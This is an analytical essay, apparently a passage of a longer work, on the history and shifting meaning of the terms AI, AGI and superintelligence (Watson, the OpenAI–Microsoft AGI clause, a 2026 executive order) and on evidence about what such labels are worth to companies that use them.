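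A flat stretch in a record can mislead people too. In 2012 the speech researcher Roger Moore thought that error rates for recognising conversational speech were levelling off at 20–50%. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported that a Microsoft system had reached 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. Professional transcribers, who received the same recordings as part of their normal weekly workload, had error rates of 5.9% and 11.3%.

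IBM's researchers disputed the claim of parity with humans. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) points out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers also appear in the training data, which makes their voices easier to recognise. This weakens the comparison with people, but Moore's forecast was still wrong, because the CallHome error rate was also far below 20%. In a note later added to Grace's findings, the research group AI Impacts said that machine learning had progressed faster since 2013. So the measurements were a much better guide than the label to what machines could already do, but extrapolating from them was still risky.

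### The AI effect

Many AI researchers say their field gets too little credit because of the AI effect, in which people stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. If this effect explained most of the pattern, work would carry the AI label until it succeeded and then lose it.

Chess was a showpiece of AI research for decades, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. IBM said on its website for the match that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence.

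The other cases fit the AI effect poorly. Rule-based software lost the label after its sellers failed, when the word AI had become a liability. IBM's speech group never had the label, even in 1972, when it had no results. Neural networks lost it while they were in disrepute and regained it once they started winning contests, the reverse of what the effect predicts. Reputation better explains why rule-based software lost the label, and the speech group's name probably owed more to its members' training in information theory. Four cases are too few to give a meaningful percentage, but only in chess did events happen in the order the effect predicts.

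Because of this difference, it is safer for a forecaster to start from a task, such as transcribing a telephone call, and find out who does it best, whatever they call themselves. Reviewing the field's old goals would find successes forgotten through the AI effect, but it would miss work that was never called AI.

### How Watson answered quiz questions

IBM began another large project on language around 2005. It led to Watson, which competed on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011 against two of the show's greatest champions. Watson finished with $77,147, and its opponents with $24,000 and $21,600.

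Project leader David Ferrucci and colleagues described the method in *Building Watson* (2010). Suppose the clue is "This Dutch painter cut off part of his ear in Arles" (an invented example).

1. The program analyses the clue and determines that the answer should be a painter.
2. It searches a large store of documents and lists candidates, perhaps Vincent van Gogh, Paul Gauguin and Rembrandt.
3. Dozens of scoring routines compare each candidate with the evidence. One might check whether he was Dutch, and another how closely the passages that mention him match the wording of the clue.
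4. A statistical model, trained on old clues with known answers, combines the scores into a level of confidence for each candidate.
5. If the highest confidence passes a threshold, Watson presses the buzzer.

Watson's Jeopardy! win was a real advance in answering questions, and the result was indisputable. But the game suited Watson's method, because nearly every clue has one short answer that appears somewhere in print, and the engineers had thousands of old clues to train on. Watson could also decline to answer when its confidence was low. Choosing a cancer treatment is different, because doctors often have several defensible options and it can take years to learn whether they chose well.

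### Selling cognitive computing

IBM had presented Watson as artificial intelligence, but by the mid-2010s it preferred the term "cognitive computing". John Kelly, who led IBM's research, defined this in *Computing, Cognition and the Future of Knowing* (2015) as systems that "learn at scale, reason with purpose and interact with humans naturally". The definition specifies no task or success rate, so a buyer could not use it to show that a product was not cognitive.

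In 2014 IBM announced that it would invest $1 billion in a new Watson division. It launched Watson Health the following year and spent about $4 billion on companies that held health data or made medical software.

By then IBM already had a prominent customer in cancer care, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The center began working with IBM in 2012, according to Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, and announced its Oncology Expert Advisor in October 2013. It planned to apply Watson to the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients to give doctors advice on care and help them match patients with clinical trials. People used these names loosely. ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), for example, put IBM's cognitive system under "big data".

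The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that auditors found $62.1 million of spending on the project and breaches of the university system's purchasing rules. According to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*, nobody had updated the software to work with the hospital's new patient record system, so doctors couldn't use it with current data.

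The project is good evidence that a famous name and a large budget did not produce a system in clinical use. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of the system's advice, and the $62.1 million doesn't prove that the technology didn't work. *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the auditors did not evaluate its scientific or functional abilities. Even a perfect system would have been useless without current records. IBM said that the pilot had been "a success" and that the hospital could probably have taken it forward, but IBM had an obvious interest in saying so, and its statement does not establish how often the advice was right.

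The university kept using the term after the project ended. Xconomy reports that when the university next called for partners, it asked for help using the "potential of cognitive computing" in cancer treatment.

More direct evidence comes from a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which IBM trained with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In July 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations, and that the training had relied on a small number of hypothetical patients instead of real patients' records. In one example, the software suggested treating a lung cancer patient who was bleeding severely with a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this example came from a test, not from a real patient's care. IBM said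 it had improved the product in response to feedback.

Supporters could cite better results from a study at a hospital in Bengaluru, India, where the software's advice agreed with the doctors' in 93% of breast cancer cases. High agreement is reassuring about safety, but a hospital would be paying for better outcomes, and agreement doesn't show that patients did better than they would have with the doctors alone.

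In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The companies did not disclose the price, which press reports put at more than $1 billion. The gap between that price and the $4 billion IBM had spent on acquisitions is only a rough estimate of its loss. It doesn't measure Watson's abilities, because much of the business was data and medical imaging software that IBM had bought from others.

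### The return of the AI label

Meanwhile, people were starting to call neural networks "AI" again. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify the objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, two-fifths lower than the other entrants' rate of about 25%.

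Yann LeCun, one of the creators of the Bell Labs digit reader, explained the result in a 2013 email that Grace quotes. The method was his own "good old convolutional net". An extremely efficient implementation on graphics chips made the difference, because it let the team train a model on a single machine in about a week and spend eight months trying out variations. LeCun called the result a success of "big data".

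Yarden Katz argues in *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017) that "AI" had become a new name for big data. In Katz's account, large technology companies drove the rebranding, partly by hiring academics who worked on big data and partly by encouraging the idea that superhuman machines were imminent. Katz thinks confusion about what the systems could do served the companies' interests.

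Haigh says that until recently people were more likely to promote neural networks as machine learning, deep learning or big data than as AI. Artzi cites Stephanie Dick's observation that machine learning researchers did not willingly adopt the AI label, which came from outside through funding initiatives and publicity.

But a new name cannot lower an error rate in a contest with fixed rules. Besides ImageNet, neural networks won contests in recognising traffic signs and screening molecules for possible drugs. Earlier, in a project that began in 2009, Hinton and two students took months to match a speech system that Microsoft had worked on for more than a decade. Katz is right that an old technique got a more impressive name, but the technique had also become much better. An account that includes only the rebranding leaves out this improvement, which mattered most to a forecaster.

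The order of events also complicates the view that names follow funding. Haigh reports that the contest victories started the investment boom, which was at first in "machine learning". The AI label spread afterwards. It is fair to say that the name followed the money in this period, but a measured result had prompted the investment.

IBM eventually applied the AI label even to its speech research. In 2017 the company announced an error rate of 5.5% on Switchboard, down from 6.9% a year earlier. Speech Technology's *Speech Recognition Nears Human Accuracy* quotes Michael Picheny, a senior manager at IBM Watson, who credited AI technologies with improvements in "cognitive learning and speech recognition". Jelinek's group had started working on speech recognition at IBM 45 years earlier, and the company had not counted that work as AI.

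## What AGI and superintelligence have been used to mean

By the time people were calling neural networks AI again, some of the companies building them were aiming for what they called artificial general intelligence. People have used that term for almost thirty years, in a warning about war, a book title, a company charter and a contract, and its meaning has changed. Readers can work out what a label means in a new announcement by finding out who is using it, what it commits them to, and when that commitment last changed.

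Definitions usually state only what a system must be able to do before a label applies. Applying the label can also have consequences, such as ending a licence. These consequences are often in other documents, and they affect how carefully people use the label.

### From a paper about war to a research community

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories and fully automated arms production would push rival powers into a sudden arms race, because a country that started even slightly late would fall far behind. He used the term for software that could run such a war machine without people.

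Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" to mean "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". They also had to reason with general knowledge and be able to replace people almost anywhere that industry or the armed forces needed human intelligence. His examples included running a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. The machines did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. This definition is demanding and fairly concrete, but Gubrud would have faced no consequences if somebody applied the term too early.

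He also thought that a machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, because it would never tire, it would have direct access to databases, and its owners could copy it without educating each copy for twenty years. So even in 1997, AGI was not very different from superhuman intelligence.

The term spread through a different group, who did not know of Gubrud's paper. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel privately used "real AI" for machines with broad abilities, unlike the narrow programs most of the field was building. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on such machines. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that "Real AI" seemed too controversial for the title. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", seemed unfair because it implied that existing systems such as Deep Blue were weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about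 whether machines have minds. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Haigh credits Legg with popularising the term, but by Goertzel's account, Goertzel did that himself.

Goertzel liked that "artificial general intelligence" echoed psychology's "general intelligence", the factor that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He still found fault with all three words, because "artificial" suggests a tool, no real intelligence is completely general, and nobody has an entirely clear idea of what intelligence is.

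In the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel said that a main goal of promoting the field was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers for his own projects. His colleague Bruce Klein had struggled to raise funds from investors and decided to raise the profile of the whole subject first. They held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and the first full conference followed in Memphis in 2008. Goertzel found that many researchers already had ambitions to build AGI but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. The conferences were open to any method, so researchers who used the label took on a goal and some risk of ridicule without committing to a test of whether they had reached that goal.

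The name AGI came before the large sums of money, which fits badly with the view that names follow funding. Goertzel hoped the name would bring in money, but he and Klein paid for the first workshop themselves, mostly out of Klein's limited savings. In 2013 Goertzel could report a growing community but no dramatic success. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term has since steered trillions of dollars in investment.

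### The charter and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It leaves open which work counts, how to measure it and who decides. That is tolerable in a mission statement, but in July 2019 OpenAI began using the term in a commercial partnership when it announced that Microsoft would become its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies".

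*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) uses OpenAI's announcements and press reports to trace a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, so that it could keep its most valuable systems, and gave Microsoft a reason to want a later declaration, so that it would have more time to sell them.

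In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to define AGI more precisely in a 2023 agreement. According to documents OpenAI had distributed to investors, the agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

A sum of money is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it measures earnings rather than ability. A very popular product with narrow abilities could in principle earn $100 billion, while a system as capable as any office worker might not if competitors sold similar systems cheaply. The reported test also referred to what the systems could earn, so anyone applying it would still have had to forecast their earnings.

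On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Several rights and payments still depended on the panel's verdict or on AGI more generally, but Microsoft's access to models and products no longer did. The new agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI on its own or with other partners.

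In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced terms that did not mention AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge reached the same conclusion.

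| Right or payment | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not in the announcement |
| Where OpenAI may sell its products | Access for software developers only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Through any cloud provider |
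| OpenAI's payments from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI, but spread over a longer time | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

In March 2026, the contract attached a definition, a procedure and large consequences to the term AGI. By May the consequences were gone, although the definition in OpenAI's charter had not changed since 2018. The date of a commitment is therefore worth checking as well as its wording.

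### "Welcome to the AGI era"

At a press briefing before the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the rest of the briefing. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", then ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

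Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) gives Brockman's reasons. He thought it particularly important that Astra could operate a user's computer, filling out forms and working through spreadsheets and web pages, often faster than any person. He also pointed to its high score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system copes with unfamiliar tasks. He predicted that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, agreed that "AGI has arrived". But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

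Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubted that Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Such failures would be good evidence against a claim of complete human equivalence, but weaker evidence against a claim that Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, which covers only "most" valuable work.

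Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions themselves. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She concluded from the public evidence that Astra had not achieved AGI, because there was no stable definition to judge it by. Her argument supports the slightly different conclusion that nobody can say either way until they choose a definition.

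The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test Brockman had cited, replied that Astra was meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Brockman's point about computer use is a claim about capability that anyone with access to the model can check, but speed alone doesn't show how many of the forms are correct.

Siegler thought the declaration might matter less than a remark from the launch by Aidan Clark of OpenAI, who said Astra was the company's first release for which earlier models had played a significant role in supervising training. A forecaster can follow that change from one model to the next, unlike the start of an era.

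Brockman spoke a little over four months after the April agreement removed the contractual consequence of declaring AGI. The dates don't establish that OpenAI waited until it could use the word freely. It had a powerful new model to promote in September and would probably have praised Astra under any contract. The October 2025 terms had also given OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI, since verification would have ended its revenue payments and freed it to sell through other cloud companies. The April agreement therefore removed both the need to prove the claim and an incentive to make it.

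The dates show that nobody had to verify Brockman's statement. In March, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have had a strong interest in its verdict. In September, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without affecting any payment or having to persuade any outside expert. His statement is much weaker evidence of AGI than the panel's verification would have been. But it isn't evidence that Astra falls short either, so Astra's abilities need a separate assessment.

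### The case that AGI is already here

In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that the large language models of the time were already AGI, because they could do tasks that nobody had directly trained them to do.

Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. They were trained to predict the next word in a text, and he argues that this task is special because doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider range of abilities.

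One objection is that some people with brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music after losing the ability to speak or understand words, so language is a separate faculty in humans. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly divided in language models, and that the models can use other programs for tasks they do poorly. The objection doesn't refute him, because a machine could get general abilities from language even if people don't. But his reply doesn't settle how well a machine must perform before it is fair to call it "general intelligence".

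Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, another early member of the AGI community, says current systems do not qualify as AGI. He expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person and to have read far less, yet to learn and reason much better. After using Astra, Goertzel told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

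Bach asks for efficient learning, which neither Gubrud's definition nor OpenAI's charter requires. Goertzel's first complaint is an odd objection to a claim of human-level ability, since a machine that can do what Goertzel does would seem to have that ability. His second is a judgement about creativity based on a short period with one model, and it could change with the next model.

People disagree largely about what a system must be able to do to count as AGI. Someone who requires only breadth can date AGI to 2023 or earlier. Gubrud's definition would have excluded the models of that time, because nobody could have put one in charge of a mine or a battle. Two people could therefore agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Their forecasts of AGI's arrival could not be compared until they agreed on a measurable definition.

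According to Musser, the leading laboratories now want to remove the boundary between machine and human intelligence instead of redrawing it after each success, which amounts to a reversal of the AI effect. Some people have also raised the standard for "AGI". Agüera y Arcas complains that many who use the term now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious.

### Superintelligence as a danger, a goal and a team name

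The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still. *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, quotes Good's conclusion that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

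The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "superintelligence" with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used it to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Like Good, he was describing a hypothetical machine, and much of the book is about how people might fail to control it. His definition is stricter than the charter's definition of AGI, because a system could outperform people at most paid work and still be worse than the best scientists.

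Some writers use the terms interchangeably. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, treats superintelligence and AGI as two names for an intellect far beyond human abilities. A forecast for "AGI" in such an article is best compared with forecasts of superintelligence.

In 2025 large companies began using "superintelligence" in the names of their AI teams. Meta grouped its AI work under Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer. Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November, shortly after its new agreement with OpenAI allowed it to pursue AGI independently. These names described what the teams hoped to build, so a company could use the word without claiming that any existing system met Bostrom's condition.

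The older meaning also remained in use. In late 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field.

### The executive order on "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which moved the label "superintelligence" to systems already in use. It directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents.

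US agencies had been under orders to call AI "super intelligence" for about a week. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump proposed the name in a speech at the United Nations, then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

The order gives Super Intelligence the definition that federal law already gives artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, in pursuit of objectives set by people. An ordinary program that recommends films could qualify. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the order changes federal terminology but not the scope of existing law. Agencies do not have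 to rewrite earlier regulations, contracts or grants.

Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and possible changes to the existing definition of AI. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) puts that deadline at 28 November. The existing definition is set by statute, which only Congress can change.

The White House justified the new name by saying that current technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first adopted the term "artificial intelligence". Frontier systems have improved very quickly, but the Dartmouth proposal of 1955 had already described machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence and improve themselves. The order is a clear case of terminological inflation because it applies the stronger name to every system the old definition covers, including those that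 have not improved at all.

Trump's second reason was that the old name made the technology sound like a hoax. He called "artificial" a "fake word". *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the change as part of a wider effort by politicians and executives who fear that public hostility to AI and data centres will slow the industry. Huang had started calling data centres "superintelligence factories".

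The public did not take to the name. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". The poll recorded first reactions, but two months after the order, a CNN analyst found that "artificial intelligence" led in Google searches in all 50 states, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026).

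Companies were more accommodating, and some of their representatives told Lawler they would say "SI" when meeting the president or working with the federal government. Others did not expect the term to spread beyond those settings.

Official use is mixed too. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on federal websites in December. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects listed from one of its offices had "AI" in their names. The federal order set no date for agencies to finish switching, so this is weak evidence of defiance. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects that organisations will have to handle both terms, because state laws, contracts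 and supplier questionnaires will keep using "AI".

The change can also mislead anyone tracing the label later. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* now presents the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme that Trump launched in November 2025, as the country's flagship "SI-for-Science" initiative. The original text, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reproduces, describes a race to develop "artificial intelligence (AI)". A researcher who relied on the website would date the government's use of "Super Intelligence" almost a year too early, so copies made at the time are a safer source for the wording.

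## Estimating what a name is worth to those who use it

The politicians and executives who adopted "Super Intelligence" hoped a new name would change how people treat the technology. Names can have that effect, but it is hard to measure because a company that takes a fashionable name has often changed its business too. If its shares then rise, investors may be paying for the name, the new business or both.

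The best evidence of what a speaker gains from a label comes from cases in which the name changed and little else did. This gain matters because somebody who gains a lot from a claim, and loses little if it is false, would probably make it whether or not it was true.

### Share prices after a change of name

Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that took internet-related "dotcom" names. The companies' abnormal returns, the part of a share's gain that movements in the wider market don't explain, totaled about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. The effect was similar whether or not a company did much business on the internet, which makes it hard to argue that investors were reacting to news about the business.

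Cooper and his colleagues found no decline after the announcement and called the increase in value permanent. That seems too strong, since the prices were set during a boom and internet shares crashed from 2000. But an executive who wanted to sell shares or raise money soon after the name change needed the gain to last only a few months.

Investment funds show a similar pattern. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Mutual Fund Name Change May Equal Gain*, Cooper, Rau and Huseyin Gulen found that funds renamed after a then popular investment style took in new money equal to 30% of their size over the next year. Investors had withdrawn money from these funds the year before, and the inflow did not depend on performance.

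Invezz's *US firms pivot to AI as markets reward hype but punish missteps* (2026) reports that shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose more than sixfold after it became NewBird AI, and that Myseum's rose nearly 150% after it added "AI" to its name. These cases are a poor guide to the typical gain, because journalists write about the companies whose shares jump. Keenable's *Rename pops of 129–582% in a day, but the gains mostly melt* counts only about 27 to 33 AI rebrands among US-listed companies since 2023.

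Large, established companies seem to gain much less. Bhatti examined 138 announcements of AI investment by 53 companies in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, from 2019 to 2023. The average gain on the day of the announcement was 0.114%, too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison is loose because these companies were announcing investments, not changing their names. Still, a label plausibly matters more for a small company when investors know little else about it.

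### What companies say and whom they hire

Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared what managers said about AI with the staff their companies employed. The sample covered 721 US companies outside the technology industry from 2016 to mid-2024. Li took managers' statements from their prepared remarks on quarterly calls with investors and kept only those about current, in-house AI work. Li measured AI staffing as the share of a company's jobs whose descriptions on employees' résumés used AI terms.

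Companies that talked more about AI also employed more AI staff, apparently because large, well-funded companies did more of both. But when a company talked about AI more than usual, its share of AI staff did not rise over the next two years. Before 2019, such talk had predicted hiring. Some companies may since have started renting AI systems instead of hiring people to build them. Li excluded statements about outsourcing, which only partly solves this problem.

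More AI talk was associated with slightly higher returns in the three days around an earnings announcement. Li gives the effect of a typical increase in talk as 0.25 basis points, or 0.0025%. Even if Li meant 0.25%, that is tiny compared with the dotcom effect. Over nine months to a year, the market marked down companies that talked about AI but did no AI hiring afterwards.

Li offers evidence on motive. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, companies whose chief executives' wealth depended most on the share price increased their talk of AI far more than those whose chief executives' wealth depended on it least. AI hiring showed no clear difference between the two groups.

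In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, Wen and Guo (2026) report much the same for Chinese listed companies from 2018 to mid-2025. Heavy AI rhetoric did not predict investment, but it did precede unusually high returns for three to six months and unusually low ones later in the year. The gap between rhetoric and investment was wider at companies that had trouble raising money. Their measure is weaker than Li's, though, because it multiplies the frequency of AI terms by an AI model's rating of how exaggerated the company's slides were. A score designed to pick out exaggeration is likely to predict real investment poorly.

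Counts of mentions alone are even weaker evidence. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) reports that the number of Chinese listed companies mentioning AI in their quarterly communications grew by more than 380% between late 2022 and mid-2025. It treats this as a sign of inflated claims, on the grounds that real use could not plausibly have grown so fast. Some of the claims were probably inflated, but ChatGPT came out early in that period, and many companies had something new to report.

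### The European "AI startups"

For *The State of AI 2019*, the London investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 supposed AI startups in 13 countries and found evidence in 1,580 of them, or 56%, that AI was material to what the company offered. The Irish Times' *Many of Europe's artificial intelligence start-ups have no AI* explains that the firm relied on public information and interviews with executives. The report is the source of the widely repeated statistic that 40% of Europe's AI startups don't use AI, but a lack of such evidence doesn't prove that a company had no AI.

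Not all the others had lied, either. HEC Paris, a business school, reports that the label often came from third-party analytics websites. Skyscape, which searched for unused rooftop space, was on the list although it did not yet use AI. But startups had little reason to correct the mistake, since companies labelled as AI attracted 15–50% more funding than other technology firms.

That range combines any value of the label with the effects of other factors. Many of the companies were building AI, and MMC Ventures says they needed more money because their staff were expensive, their teams were larger and their first products took longer. Investors were also competing for a limited number of AI companies. Isolating the label's effect would require comparing the 1,250 startups without evidence of AI with similar software startups that nobody had called AI companies.

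### One system under several names

Experiments can isolate the effect of a name. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of several terms for a decision-making system, so any average difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the term.

In the first experiment, 397 people each rated one of ten terms. They thought "artificial intelligence" sounded more capable than "machine learning", "algorithm" or "automated system". They then judged how well the system would do compared with a person on 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. On these ratings, no other term differed significantly from "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues caution that the comparison with a person may have hidden an effect by making every term sound like "not a human".

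In the second experiment, 622 people judged a description of a system that assigned or evaluated work. They trusted the system more and considered it fairer when it was called an "algorithm" than when it was called "artificial intelligence." The name's effect varied by task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for evaluating employees and the worst for assigning maintenance jobs.

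Most participants lived in Britain, none had money at stake, and the experiments took place before ChatGPT. Even so, the results suggest that a label's value depends on the audience. "AI" may help a company raise money from investors but make its customers or employees more suspicious. The results also suggest that asking about a specific task is a simple way for anyone judging a system to guard against the label's influence.

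### Cheap claims and costly claims

A claim is cheap if it costs the speaker little more when it is false than when it is true. A television campaign may cost millions, but the company pays the same for it whether or not the product works. A costly claim is much more expensive for a company whose product doesn't work, which gives that company a reason not to make it.

Legal penalties can make false claims costly. Several US authorities have acted against "AI washing", the practice of making false or exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI.

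The shopping app Nate was a more serious case. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million after telling investors that the app's AI could complete purchases without human help, except in rare cases. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with fraud, and the SEC also sued him. According to the indictment, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand.

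The same month, the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general writing, little better than chance, because the underlying model worked well only on academic texts.

Saniger and Workado both made claims that others could check. If they had said only that their products were "powered by AI", the authorities would have had much more trouble proving them wrong. Enforcement therefore makes specific false claims riskier but does less to deter vague labels, and it may encourage companies to stay vague.

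The table runs roughly from cheap to costly.

| Claim | What the speaker loses if it is false | How the speaker can limit the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slogan, such as "the AGI era" | Some reputation | Leave the term undefined |
| Statement in a regulated filing | Fines, lawsuits, sometimes a criminal charge | Use wording too vague to disprove |
| Price guarantee | Money on every failure | Write narrow conditions for a payout |
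| Published held-out test, one whose answers the system cannot have met in training | Credibility, as soon as others repeat the test | Run many tests and publish the best result |

Suppose a vendor charges $2 to check a lease and guarantees the work by paying the customer $10 whenever the software misses a termination clause. If the software misses a clause in 2% of leases, the vendor pays out an average of 20 cents per lease and can still make a profit. At 30%, it pays out $3 per lease, which is more than it charges, so a vendor that knew its software was that bad would not offer those terms for long.

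The held-out test comes last because it gives outsiders direct evidence of what the system can do, but it belongs there only if the company commits to publishing the result before seeing it, or lets someone else run the test. The same claim can also change position on the scale. OpenAI had much less at stake in declaring AGI once its contract with Microsoft no longer attached consequences to that declaration.

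### Working out a speaker's gain

A rough estimate needs three figures: what the speaker gains if people believe the claim, the chance that somebody exposes it if it is false, and what the speaker loses if that happens.

expected gain from a false claim = gain − (chance of exposure × loss)

Suppose a startup could raise $10 million without an AI label. The low end of the funding premium, 15%, would add $1.5 million. Most of that may reflect the real costs of building AI, so assume that only a tenth, $150,000, comes from the label. If the startup has no AI and runs a 5% risk of a $400,000 penalty, the expected loss is $20,000, and the label is still worth $130,000. But if exposure would destroy a company worth $10 million, the same 5% risk means an expected loss of $500,000, more than the $150,000 the label brings in.

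The result depends heavily on the guesses, so it is worth trying several. The gain should also match the audience. It might be a higher share price for a listed company, easier recruitment for a laboratory, or a larger budget for an official.

When a startup stands to gain a lot from a claim, the claim by itself should barely change a forecaster's estimate. The large gain doesn't prove that the claim is false, because an honest startup would gain the same $150,000.

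### AGI as "deep hype"

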